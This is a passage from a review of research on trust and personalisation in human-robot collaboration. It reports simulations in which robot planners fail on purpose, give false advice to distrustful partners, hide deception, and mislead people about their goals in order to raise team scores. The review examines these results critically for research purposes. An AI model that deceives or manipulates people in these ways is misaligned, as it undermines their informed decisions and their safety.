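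At each step, the robot holds a probability for every level of trust from 1 to 7. It reaches for an object and watches what the person does. If they let it take the glass, high trust becomes more probable, and if they step in, low trust does. The robot then adjusts the probabilities again to allow for the effect of its own success or failure. It follows the policy that maximizes the expected total

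$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the number of points scored at step $t$, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later points count slightly less. An action can raise this total by scoring points immediately. It can also do so by revealing how much the person trusts the robot, or by changing that trust so that later actions score more.

### Clearing the bottles first

For a robot that never drops anything, the computed plan is to take the bottles first and the glass last. People seldom stop a robot from taking a bottle, and each success raises their trust before the robot reaches for the glass. The robot loses little by waiting, because by the fifth step discounting has reduced the value of the glass by only about 4%. A robot that ignores trust goes for the largest reward first, so it takes the glass, then the can, then the bottles.

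Chen and colleagues compared the two orders. In the online experiment mentioned earlier, with 201 participants, starting with the bottles reduced interventions over the can by 54% and over the glass by 31%. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten with each order. When the bottles came first, nobody took the can from the robot, and interventions over the glass were 71% lower. Teams with the bottles-first robot also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

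The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so each intervention over the glass gave up three points, and intervening less could only help. If the robot broke half the glasses, letting it continue would lose three points on average, and people would do better to intervene every time. Clearing the bottles first would probably reassure them just as much, because watching the robot clear three bottles doesn't show whether it can hold a glass.

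### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. If the person leaves the glass to this robot, the team loses 7.8 points on average, so it does better when the person steps in. When the robot could choose only the order of the objects, it reached for the glass first, because the person trusted it least at the start and was most likely to intervene then.

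The researchers next allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The new policy begins with the can, as a test. If the person takes the can, the robot infers that their trust is already low, so it doesn't need to lower that trust further before trying the glass. If the person lets the robot take the can, it infers that their trust is high. It then fails on purpose with the bottles, so that the person will probably stop it when it reaches for the glass.

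The robot gives up at most 0.9 points by failing with all three bottles, but it loses 7.8 points if the glass is unprotected. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, that increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The result supports the claim that maximizing trust can make a team perform worse, but the 0.29-point gap is small next to the nine points for a broken glass. It is also unclear how much the deliberate failures contributed to the gap, because Chen and colleagues give no average for the best policy without them.

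They did not try this policy on people, whose reactions might differ from the model's. In an online experiment reported in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, further successes restored the robot's perceived reliability, so a household robot might have to keep dropping things to keep people alert. Lower trust also may not make people more careful. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy.

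### Asking for help

Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, and their model made it attempt every object, so it could not leave the glass for the person. If it could have, and the person had left everything else to the arm, the two together could have scored 2.9 points instead of losing 1.36.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes an experiment with a robot that can ask for help. People watched a simulated robot take objects from grocery shelves and could take over with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 97% of easy pickups and 75% of hard ones, where something blocked the direct path. The team gained 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, and got nothing if the person interrupted. If the robot asked for help and the person did the job, the team gained 1 point.

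The researchers estimated a trust model from 33 students and used it to compute the robot's policy. The robot never asks for help with easy pickups. It asks for help with hard ones unless it estimates a probability above about 0.73 that the person's trust is high. Eighteen other people worked with both this robot and one that never asked. With the robot that asked, their median score was 84 and their average trust was 50.7 on a questionnaire scored out of 100. With the other robot, the figures were 69 and 44.9.

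The planner could take long-term trust into account, but this made little difference to when the robot asked. A hard pickup earns 1.25 points on average if the person doesn't interrupt, and asking earns 1, so a robot that looked only one pickup ahead should ask whenever the chance of being left alone is below 80%. In the model, people leave the robot alone 94% of the time when their trust is high and 43% of the time when it is low. The chance therefore reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is 0.73, the same threshold the planner used. The robot asked mainly to avoid being interrupted. The evidence that asking restores trust is also weak, since the estimated probability that a request turns low trust into high trust is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17.

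Every hard pickup has a one-in-four chance of failing, but under this policy the robot asks for help only when it thinks the person doubts it. This is a poor choice for safety because someone who trusts the robot completely gets no request, even though they are the least likely to stop a mistake.

The same model gives a reason not to clear the bottles first when trust has already been lost. In the model, a success with an easy pickup never turned low trust into high trust, while a success with a hard one did so with probability 0.64. Chen and colleagues found that successes with bottles raised trust, but the two results may be compatible, because a model with only two levels of trust cannot represent a small increase.

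### Advice that the robot wants people to reject

A robot that gives advice can exploit a person's distrust. In the simulated search for threats by Guo and colleagues, a robot that assumes reverse psychology can advise against protective gear and expect a distrustful partner to put it on.

The planner exploited this by giving false advice whenever trust was below roughly 0.5. When the partner discovers that the advice was wrong, trust falls again, which makes the next false advice more effective. For a robot that maximizes only the mission score, a partner who almost never believes it is as useful as one who almost always does. The planner also gave false advice when trust was slightly above 0.5, because failures change trust faster than successes do, so very low trust was quicker to reach than very high trust.

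To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for advice that proves right:

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{advice at site } k \text{ proves right}].$$

Here $R_m$ is the mission reward, which counts injuries and lost time, and $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The weight $\lambda(k)$ falls from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last. With this bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations while several sites remained. Near the end, it still manipulated partners who had low trust in it, because it had little time left to benefit from winning their trust.

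How much the bonus worsened the robot's score depended on the starting level of trust and on how the partner actually behaved. In the simulations below, the robot always assumed reverse psychology and detected threats accurately. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | A partner who doesn't follow the advice | Mission reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Does the opposite | −798 | −801 |
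| 0.67 | Uses their own judgement | −716 | −698 |
| 0.33 | Does the opposite | −768 | −833 |
| 0.33 | Uses their own judgement | −809 | −763 |

Manipulation helped substantially only when trust started low and the partner actually did the opposite. In that case, the bonus made the score about 8% worse and left final trust at 0.35 instead of 0.22. When the partner used their own judgement, the bonus improved the score. A robot that assumed from the start that people use their own judgement never learned to manipulate them. The choice of assumption therefore matters as much as the choice of reward, but the study did not test either on people.

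Rewarding a robot for gaining trust is also different from rewarding it for honesty. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated the card game Cheat, in which players put cards face down and may lie about them. If someone calls out a suspected lie, the cards are turned over. The robot advises its partner when to call, and secretly knows whether the opponent is lying. When trained only for team performance, the robot learned to manipulate a distrustful partner with false advice. It did so 3,484 times when the opponent was lying, which led the partner to call and could expose the advice as false. It did so only 454 times when the opponent was honest and the cards stayed face down.

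When the reward also counted trust, the robot gave false advice that risked exposure in only 192 cases, but false advice that would stay hidden rose to 1,468 cases. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between performance and trust. The result is worrying for anyone who hopes that rewarding trust will make a robot honest, because the partner would not discover most of the remaining deception. The accuracy of the partner's decisions at low trust also fell from 73% to 42%.

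Mangalindan and colleagues intend to use the delivery model they estimated to compute a policy for managing trust. The model would create a similar incentive, since denial was the message that best preserved high trust. Their planner would need a separate rule against lying, because a reward for trust would favour false denials as well as true ones.

### Misleading people about what the robot wants

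So far, trust has meant confidence that the robot will do a job well. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) uses the word to mean the assumption that a robot acts only to achieve its goal and isn't trying to influence the person watching.

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates in a round, but they cannot both carry at once. Both get one point for every plate on the table. Carrying $u$ plates in a round takes $0.2u^2$ points from the robot's score or $0.25u^2$ from the person's. If the person knew how small the robot's penalty is, the robot would bring two plates in each round, and it would score 2.4 and the person 4. But the person doesn't know, so the robot brings one plate in the first round and none in the second. The person concludes from the first round that carrying is hard for the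 robot and brings two plates in the second. The table ends up with three plates instead of four, the robot's score rises to 2.8, and the person's falls to 2.

Suspicion protects people only if they know something about the robot. In the model, a person who allows that the robot may be manipulating them but has no idea how hard carrying is for it ends up with the same two points. A suspicious person who is already fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot is not fooled, and the robot brings all four plates.

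Misleading someone can also benefit them. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it cared little about the goal, so they took over. Both did better than when the robot pushed honestly. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's behaviour as the model predicted, the misleading robot sometimes did worse than the other robots.

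Losey and Sadigh then tested a simple version on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a cart. In half the trials, the robot pushed the pole off balance at the start so that the person would do more of the work. People did more work, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although this was one of its goals. They felt they understood this robot about as well as the honest one in the other trials, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

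The intended use is in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave a patient with too little to do. A stroke patient might welcome a robot that makes her use her weak arm, but if she falsely believes that it has stopped supporting her, she may grab at something or lose her balance. A false belief about a robot's goals can therefore be physically dangerous even when the exercise is good for the patient.

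### Influence over other drivers

Some robots have reasons to influence people who are not their users. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way stop letting it in. Earlier controllers prevented this by making the car hard to predict, but that also makes people trust it less.

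BAIT estimates how strongly the driver expects the car to give way and weighs two costs against each other:

$$C = \beta\,C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}.$$

The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when the driver can tell that the car will be accommodating. In the adaptive version, $\beta$ switches between 0 and 1 from one merge to the next. The car becomes harder to predict if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if the driver seems too sure that the car will yield. It becomes predictable again once neither condition holds.

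In every version, the controller in effect rejects planned movements whose predicted risk of a collision or a failed merge is too high. It trades influence against trust, but does not give up collision avoidance for either. This protection depends on how well the car predicts what the driver will do.

Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and each completed 20 merges in a row with each of three controllers. Their median ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

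| Rating | Trust only | Adaptive | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The adaptive car held drivers back about as effectively as the influence-only car, and drivers trusted it significantly more. However, its trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and it made drivers as tense as the influence-only car did. Drivers also found it harder to anticipate than the trust-only car, with a median rating of 4 against 6. Their lower trust in it was probably well calibrated, since it really was harder to predict.

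The adaptive controller also ran on a real car, which merged in front of a human driver ten times. The other driver has not bought the car or agreed to work with it, and gains nothing when it merges successfully. Human drivers sometimes bluff one another in traffic, and a car that always gives way may never get into the lane. That is a reason to let the car assert itself, but it doesn't depend on any benefit to the other driver. The kitchen robot could similarly teach a dinner guest to let it through a doorway by approaching unpredictably.

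### When shaping trust might be legitimate

Roboticists who let a robot influence trust usually defend it as a way to improve calibration. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People often trust a robot too much or too little, and they lose by it.
2. A robot that works in front of people changes their trust whatever it does.
3. The robot knows how reliable it is at a task and can estimate how much a person trusts it.
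4. When a person's trust moves closer to the robot's reliability, their decisions serve their own goals better.
5. Influence that helps people serve their own goals is legitimate.

If all this is true, a robot may shape a person's trust whenever doing so improves calibration. The claim that influence is unavoidable is the hardest to dispute. The kitchen robot has to pick up something first, and its choice affects trust even if it starts with the glass. But this doesn't make every method of influence acceptable. A doctor cannot avoid affecting a patient's mood, yet still may not lie about a test result.

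**Deception.** Suppose the kitchen robot drops three bottles on purpose so that Maria's brother will guard the wine glasses. He now has a more accurate view of how it handles glasses, but he also wrongly believes that it can't hold a bottle. The plan improves the calibration of his trust only if a single number represents his trust in everything the robot does, a simplification that Chen and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. Deliberate failures would also corrupt the feedback that the robot learns from. If he rates the dropped bottles as failures, the robot may try to correct a fault that it doesn't have.

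A robot would rarely need to deceive people to keep broken glass away from a child, because a robot that can choose to drop a bottle can also choose to leave the glass where it is. A defender could argue that preventing the injury matters more than avoiding a false belief about bottles, and many people would accept the deception if it were the only way to prevent the injury.

**Consent.** People can agree to some kinds of influence without knowing when it will happen, as they do with fire drills. A stroke patient could agree to let her robot sometimes help less than it could, and she would still have to use her arm when it did. Clearing the bottles first would probably also work if the robot announced it. But deliberate failures work best on someone who has not been told about them. If Maria's brother knows that some drops are staged, he learns less from each drop about what the robot can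 do, so his trust should change less. The family's consent also would not cover guests or other drivers.

**The robot may misjudge its own ability.** Suppose it estimates that it succeeds with 90% of wine glasses but actually succeeds with 60%. It would calculate that each glass people leave to it gains 1.8 points on average, when each one loses 1.8. The robot would then try to raise trust when people ought to step in, and if it succeeded, it would remove the interventions that might have exposed its mistake. Chen and colleagues assume that the robot's abilities are known and fixed. But a robot that keeps learning may become worse with glasses after an update and go on reassuring people based on an old estimate.

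The robot can also be wrong about people's goals. If Maria's brother minds a broken glass three times as much as the points table shows, his penalty is 27 and his break-even rate is 90%. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would then be persuading him to take a risk he has good reason to refuse.

The robot could instead tell people how well it does each job. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), before a robot tried to put a can of Coke in a basket, participants could read that its estimated success rate was three out of five and that it might drop the can on the counter. They could also read that it had succeeded seven times out of ten at a similar task, moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. An estimate of three out of five for the wine glass would be enough for Maria's brother to know he should step in, and it would not mislead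 him about bottles.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend other ways to be open about a robot's limits, including showing people where it is likely to fail and using movements that express what it cannot do. They also propose "capability onboarding", in which people test the robot's limits in structured sessions before using it unsupervised. Demonstrating a real weakness may lower trust as much as staging a failure would, but it gives people accurate information about the robot.

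A robot that openly states its confidence can also mislead people. Pagliarani and colleagues note that the way a machine presents its confidence changes how people use it. A robot that misjudges its own ability will also give people the wrong number. But people can compare a stated number with what happens, whereas with hidden trust-shaping they may not know there is a claim to check. If the robot claims to succeed with 90% of glasses and breaks four of the first ten, the family has grounds to doubt the claim.

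Some people in the room will miss the explanation or be unable to use it. A guest may arrive after the onboarding session, and a toddler can't learn much from a percentage or a dropped bottle. If the robot is safe around the toddler only when an adult is ready to intervene, it should pick up the glass only after checking that an adult is watching.

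## How robots learn personal preferences, and what this gains

In the table-clearing experiments, the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, including a nine-point penalty for breaking a wine glass. A robot can instead estimate a reward from Maria's choices between two behaviours or from her pushes on its arm. If she takes over the controls, it can also learn to copy what she does.

### Choices between two behaviours

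To learn from a person's choices, a robot needs a compact description of each behaviour. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) describe a complete behaviour $\xi$ by a few numbers called its *features*, $\Phi(\xi)$. For a robot that carries cups through a kitchen, these might be its speed and its smallest distance from a person. A reward function $R$ turns the features into a single number, which is higher the more the person likes the behaviour. The robot cannot observe this number, so it looks for the reward function that makes the person's choices most probable.

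That requires a formula for how rewards lead to choices. Dennler and colleagues use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that someone prefers behaviour B to behaviour A is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = S\big(R(B) - R(A)\big),$$

where $S$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Chen and colleagues' trust model. If both behaviours have the same reward, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if B's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The model therefore allows for inconsistent choices, mostly between behaviours that a person likes about equally. Roboticists have also applied the idea to cars. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier work in which a computer learned someone's preferred driving style from their choices between pairs of trajectories.

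Suppose the kitchen robot has to learn how to carry cups past Maria. Its reward is $R = w_s s + w_d d$, where $s$ is its speed, $d$ is its smallest distance from her, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_d$ start at zero. It can show her four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Speed (metres per second) | Smallest distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 |

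The robot shows her A and B, and she chooses B. After each choice, it adjusts the weights by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-P)\,\big[\Phi(\text{chosen}) - \Phi(\text{rejected})\big].$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigned to her choice beforehand, so a surprising choice changes the weights more than an expected one. The step size $\eta$ is 5 in this example. B is 0.4 metres per second slower than A and 0.6 metres farther away, and $P$ was 50%, so the weights become −1.0 for speed and 1.5 for distance. The model now gives the same choice a probability of 79%.

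The robot still can't tell whether Maria minds speed or closeness, because B was both slower and farther away. So it asks her to choose between C, which is fast but distant, and D, which is slow but close. If she chooses C, the weights become about −0.2 for speed and 2.6 for distance, so distance matters to her much more than speed. If she chooses D, they become about −2.2 and −0.4, so she mainly minds speed. A real system would repeat these adjustments over many choices. Dennler and colleagues had people rank several behaviours at once and counted every pair in a ranking as a choice, so a ranking of four behaviours gives six choices.

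The robot can learn only differences in reward from Maria's choices. Adding 100 to the reward of every behaviour would leave all the probabilities the same, so the robot cannot tell whether Maria likes B or just dislikes it less than A. Dennler and colleagues assume that every behaviour on offer completes the task without errors. In a kitchen, somebody has to make sure of this before the robot asks. Otherwise Maria might have to choose between a knife that passes 20 centimetres from her and one that passes 30 centimetres away, and the robot would learn from her answer as from any other.

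The features also limit what a robot can learn. With a positive weight on distance and nothing to balance it, the kitchen robot would stay as far from Maria as the room allows. To represent a preference for 1.3 metres, the designer would have to add something, such as a penalty for long detours.

Dennler and colleagues tried to learn the features from users instead of having an engineer choose them. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small home robot that looks for lost items. Participants could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements and try out the ones that interested them. A neural network then learned to give similar features to the signals a person tried, and different features to the ones they ignored. In a test with 42 other people, these features captured preferences better, and with fewer questions, than features a network had learned from the signals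 alone.

### Pushes on the arm

Engineers have usually treated a push on a robot's arm as a disturbance. The arm gives way while someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path, so Maria would have to push it every time it came too close. *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2017) instead treated the push as information about the reward. Researchers still cite it in work on corrections, including *OopsieRecover* (2026).

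In a simple version of this method, the robot starts from the path it had planned, $\xi_R$. It uses the direction and strength of the push to work out a corrected path, $\xi_H$, and then compares the features of the two:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big].$$

Suppose the weights are −0.2 for speed and 2.6 for distance, and the robot is about to pass Maria at 0.8 metres. She pushes the arm outwards, so the corrected path would pass her at 1.1 metres. If $\alpha$ is 2, the weight on distance rises by 0.6 to 3.2. The robot plans the rest of the movement with the new weight and uses it again the next time it passes her.

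This rule is nearly the same as the one for choices. Maria has in effect chosen the corrected path over the planned one, though she supplied the better option herself. Unlike the rule for choices, this one has no factor of $1-P$, so a push of a given size changes the weights by the same amount however confident the robot already was.

A push can easily change more than the person intended. If Maria's push also slowed the arm from 0.8 to 0.6 metres per second, the weight on speed would fall from −0.2 to −0.6. The robot would move more slowly in future, although she only wanted more room. A designer could reduce such errors by having the robot update only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. Pushes that aren't meant as corrections are harder to deal with, such as when a toddler grabs the gripper or Maria bumps into it with a tray.

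Pushing also requires people to touch a moving robot, which a minimum distance should prevent. Someone in a wheelchair on the other side of the table may be unable to reach the arm, and the robot would then learn only from people who can.

### Takeovers

A demonstration shows a robot a task done well. A robot that has learned only from demonstrations will make small errors, which can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by collecting an expert's actions in the situations the robot itself gets into. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over.

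The training itself is simple. While the person is in control, the robot records what it senses, $x_i$, and what the person does, $a_i^H$. A computer then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \big\lVert \pi(x_i) - a_i^H \big\rVert^2.$$

This formula contains no reward. If Maria's brother takes over to steer a full cup around a laptop, the robot learns to repeat his movements in similar situations, but it doesn't estimate what he was trying to protect. It might therefore fail to steer a cup around a phone.

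Copying also assumes that the person did the right thing. *ROVE* (2026) warns that people who take over a humanoid often do so imperfectly, and that a robot trained to copy them can pick up hesitant, inefficient or even wrong behaviour. It learns to estimate how promising each situation is, and uses this estimate to get a better policy from recordings of mixed quality. *BEE* (2026) stores the action the robot had proposed together with the person's correction, and learns the difference between them. It also accounts for how consistent the corrections are in each dimension of the movement. Of the methods compared, it had the highest success rate on every task and the lowest intervention rate on the real-world tasks.

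### Corrections in vision-language-action models

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, combined demonstrations, takeovers and practice in a vision-language-action model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The company says that getting a robot to succeed half of the time from demonstrations is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert ready to take over, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end if the attempt fails. A second neural network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. The training software uses these predictions to estimate whether each action left the robot better off than expected, and labels the action "Advantage: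 positive" or "Advantage: negative". It then trains the policy on good and bad actions together with their labels. When the robot performs a task, the policy always gets the positive label as an input, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

Every human correction is automatically labeled positive. Amin and colleagues note that this is reasonable only if experts always correct the robot well. They also say corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over is disruptive, people do it inconsistently, and it does little to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

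The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. Adding data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a mixed set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. In a separate test, a robot learned without takeovers to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time. Success labels and practice alone can therefore produce large gains. Spilling the coffee counted as a failure in the espresso task, but the results do not report spills separately.

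Two methods from 2026 make more direct use of takeovers. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) updated a policy while the robot was still working, and finished training on each task in less than an hour. For one task, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the training data came from 41 successful attempts totaling 21.6 minutes, with people in control for about 48 seconds. They labeled each stretch of movement as human or robot during training, then ran the robot in "human" mode. It achieved 80% of the possible progress on the task, compared with 67.5% when the new training data included only the human movements.

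Continuous updating was faster than collecting all the data first and training afterwards, and the final results were about as good across four tasks, with 20 trials of each. The training kept only attempts that an operator had confirmed as successful, so if the operator stopped the robot because its arm was swinging towards someone, the robot would learn nothing from that attempt. In the final tests, a safety stop ended the trial, and Gu and colleagues do not report how many safety stops occurred.

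*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model to takeovers. It pairs ten consecutive human actions, which last a third of a second, with what the robot's own policy would have done from the same starting point, and treats the human actions as preferred. A neural network learns from many such pairs to score actions. While the robot works, this score nudges its movements towards ones that people would prefer, without changing the original policy. The training also limits the strength of the nudges and discourages them near actions from expert demonstrations.

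A robot arm used this method to plug in Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger. It succeeded in 90.5% of 200 trials, compared with 69% for the original policy and 84.5% for a policy retrained to copy the takeovers. The takeovers for each task totaled less than five minutes. However, these "preferences" were about how to get a plug into a socket, and almost any operator would have shared them.

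Vision-language-action models are less good at following a particular person's wishes. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 312 simulated household tasks and scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. A robot told to put a mug on the table might also have to avoid part of the table, turn the mug's handle outwards, or use a coaster because the user likes to protect surfaces. Current models struggled to follow such preferences without extra training. They could learn the preferences from demonstrations, but still had difficulty applying them to new tasks and handling conflicts between them.

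Mixing in demonstrations without preferences helped the models keep their ordinary skills, but could weaken their learning of preferences about motion. These include keeping away from an object or area, so they are the most likely to matter for safety. The benchmark also gives each preference in words, and doesn't test whether a robot can infer it from months of living with someone. *TacStyle* (2026) likewise separates the task from the style a person wants, and accepts requests such as "more gently than before".

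In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies upload data and fine-tune its latest models for their own robots.

### What personalisation improves

To measure the benefit of personalisation, researchers have to compare a robot that has learned about a particular person with one that is equally capable but has not. Otherwise, they could mistake greater competence for personalisation. A robot that folds twice as many shirts, for example, is more useful to anyone who wants shirts folded. A stricter test would give some people a robot that had learned from somebody else. If they did just as well with it, the benefit would come from something other than the match between robot and person.

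*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the first kind of comparison. Its feeding robot has to choose where to put the plate, how to hold its arm, and which sauce to dip the food in. Fixed rules exclude choices that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach. The robot chooses among the many remaining options based on what it has learned about the user. To learn their preferences for arm position and sauce, it asks whether the arm is blocking their view and which sauce they would like.

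In a web-based study with 60 participants, people significantly preferred the method's choices to those of a version that did not personalise. This is good evidence that the method learned something about them, but they judged the choices online, not while a robot was feeding them. The method was also demonstrated on a real robot over five meals, the first four simulated. At the fifth, the robot moved the plate to avoid blocking the user's view and chose ketchup. When someone introduced a new drink, the robot applied what it had learned about the user's view to the drink.

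Tutoring is a well-known example of personalisation. Andriella and colleagues cite one of its best-known results, an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which a personalised robot tutor produced greater learning gains than personalised tutors that were only a voice or a figure on a screen. Because all the tutors were personalised, the difference shows the value of the robot's physical presence, not how much students gained from personalisation.

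For industrial arms, *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) covers 80 studies. In one, a robot matched its speed to the worker's during an assembly task. Production stayed high, and the worker's stress, measured from heart signals, fell. In another, adjusting the robot's speed to both stress and pace worked better than adjusting it to pace alone or not at all. These are useful gains in comfort, but they may not come from personalisation, since a robot can slow down for a stressed worker without knowing who the worker is.

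A third study in the review adjusted a robot arm's speed, its distance from the worker and how close it came to the worker's head. People experienced with such robots were happy to choose the settings themselves, while beginners preferred the system to choose for them. Beginners may be glad to avoid the effort, but they are also less likely to recognise a bad setting.

Fant-Male and Pieters excluded work on collision avoidance and on the positioning of handovers, so their review cannot show how often researchers in this field measure injuries or near misses. The studies by Amin and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, like the fleet experiments described earlier, measured how well robots completed their tasks, but not how safely.

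### A more attentive robot

Heron and Lau (2026) show how much a robot can gain just by paying attention. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, they asked people to solve a mystery with Misty, a small social robot that ran without a hidden human operator. In the first task, participants had five minutes to identify a suspect among 24 people by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had ten minutes to use technical logs to locate a missing robot, and could ask Misty for general advice.

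One version of the robot was neutral. It gave basic guidance, answered questions, and checked in briefly after long silences. The other was responsive. When it detected signs of hesitation or frustration, it offered encouragement and help without waiting for a request. These were the average results for the 24 people whose conversations with the robot worked well enough to analyse:

| Outcome | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
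|---|---|---|
| Trust experienced while working together (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust in the robot's performance (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| People who identified the suspect | 3 | 9 |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. The responsive robot may have helped people find the suspect, but that difference was not significant either, and the groups were small. Heron and Lau did not measure injuries or near misses, which were unlikely in a conversation about a puzzle.

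The effect on trust is also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers left out five of the 29 participants because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of their exchanges with the robot. They acknowledge that this may have made the effect look larger. After adjustment for participants' native language and earlier attitudes to robots, the estimated gain in experienced trust was about 15 points without these five and 7 points with them. With them, plausible values ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 17. People with unfamiliar accents may gain less from this kind of design, because the robot has little to respond to when it can't understand them.

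The responsive robot reacted to each person's mood without building a lasting model of them, so the study supports attentiveness rather than personalisation. It also doesn't show whether the extra trust was well calibrated. People trusted the responsive robot much more without solving significantly more of the puzzle, which could be a sign of too much trust. But 84% of exchanges with the responsive robot were coded as containing helpful guidance, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

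### When a personal model makes a robot safer

Personalisation can also make a robot safer, because people differ in what they can reach, how fast they can move and how steadily they can hold things. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm moves towards someone at half a metre per second. It comes 25 centimetres closer before a person who reacts in half a second starts to step back, and 75 centimetres closer if the person takes a second and a half. To have the same room, the slower person needs the arm to start half a metre further away. The robot should stop by itself in both cases, but if its sensors miss someone, that person's own reaction may be the only protection left.

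If the robot always kept as far from people as the slowest person needs, it would protect everyone, but it might be unable to work in a narrow kitchen. With a personal model, it could keep that distance only from the people who need it, provided it recognises them reliably.

A robot could hand over a cup the way many people do, by letting go when the other person pulls on it. But if the user has a tremor, their shaking hand may pull on the cup before gripping it firmly, and the robot could spill hot tea on their hand. A robot adapted to the tremor could wait for a steady grip or fill the cup only halfway. It could also ignore rapid back-and-forth movements when the user corrects its arm, so that it doesn't treat the tremor as instructions.

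Researchers have already built models of an individual's limited reach. *PARAssist* describes earlier work in which a user moved their restricted arm at random while a robot built a model of that user. Silver and colleagues tested a simulated robot that hands books to someone in bed and learns where they can reach. A handover fails if the robot holds the book out of reach. A robot that correctly learned a real person's range would save them from leaning out of bed for a book and perhaps falling.

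In factories, a robot can also change which jobs it leaves to the worker. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a system that models a person's movement, ergonomics and thinking, including how these change with fatigue, and divides tasks between person and robot accordingly. They also report that in a polishing task, a high level of automation helped people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of what was going on around them. A robot that does more of the work for a tired person may therefore leave them less able to notice its mistakes.

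A model can also be out of date. If a resident with arthritis can reach farther on good days than on bad ones, a robot that learned her range on a good day will make her reach too far on a bad one.

Learning about a person's limits can be risky. When Silver and colleagues' robot explores, it chooses the options it is least certain about, subject only to its fixed rules. To learn how far a person can reach, it picks positions where it estimates they have about a 50% chance of taking the book. This finds the limit of their reach efficiently, but a person with an injured shoulder could hurt themselves stretching for the book. It would be safer to ask the person or their therapist for a cautious limit, make that one of the fixed rules, and let the robot learn only within it.

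## What human feedback leaves out about safety

A robot that learns how far someone can reach becomes both more pleasant to use and safer. Often, though, what people like and what keeps them safe come apart. A short argument explains why:

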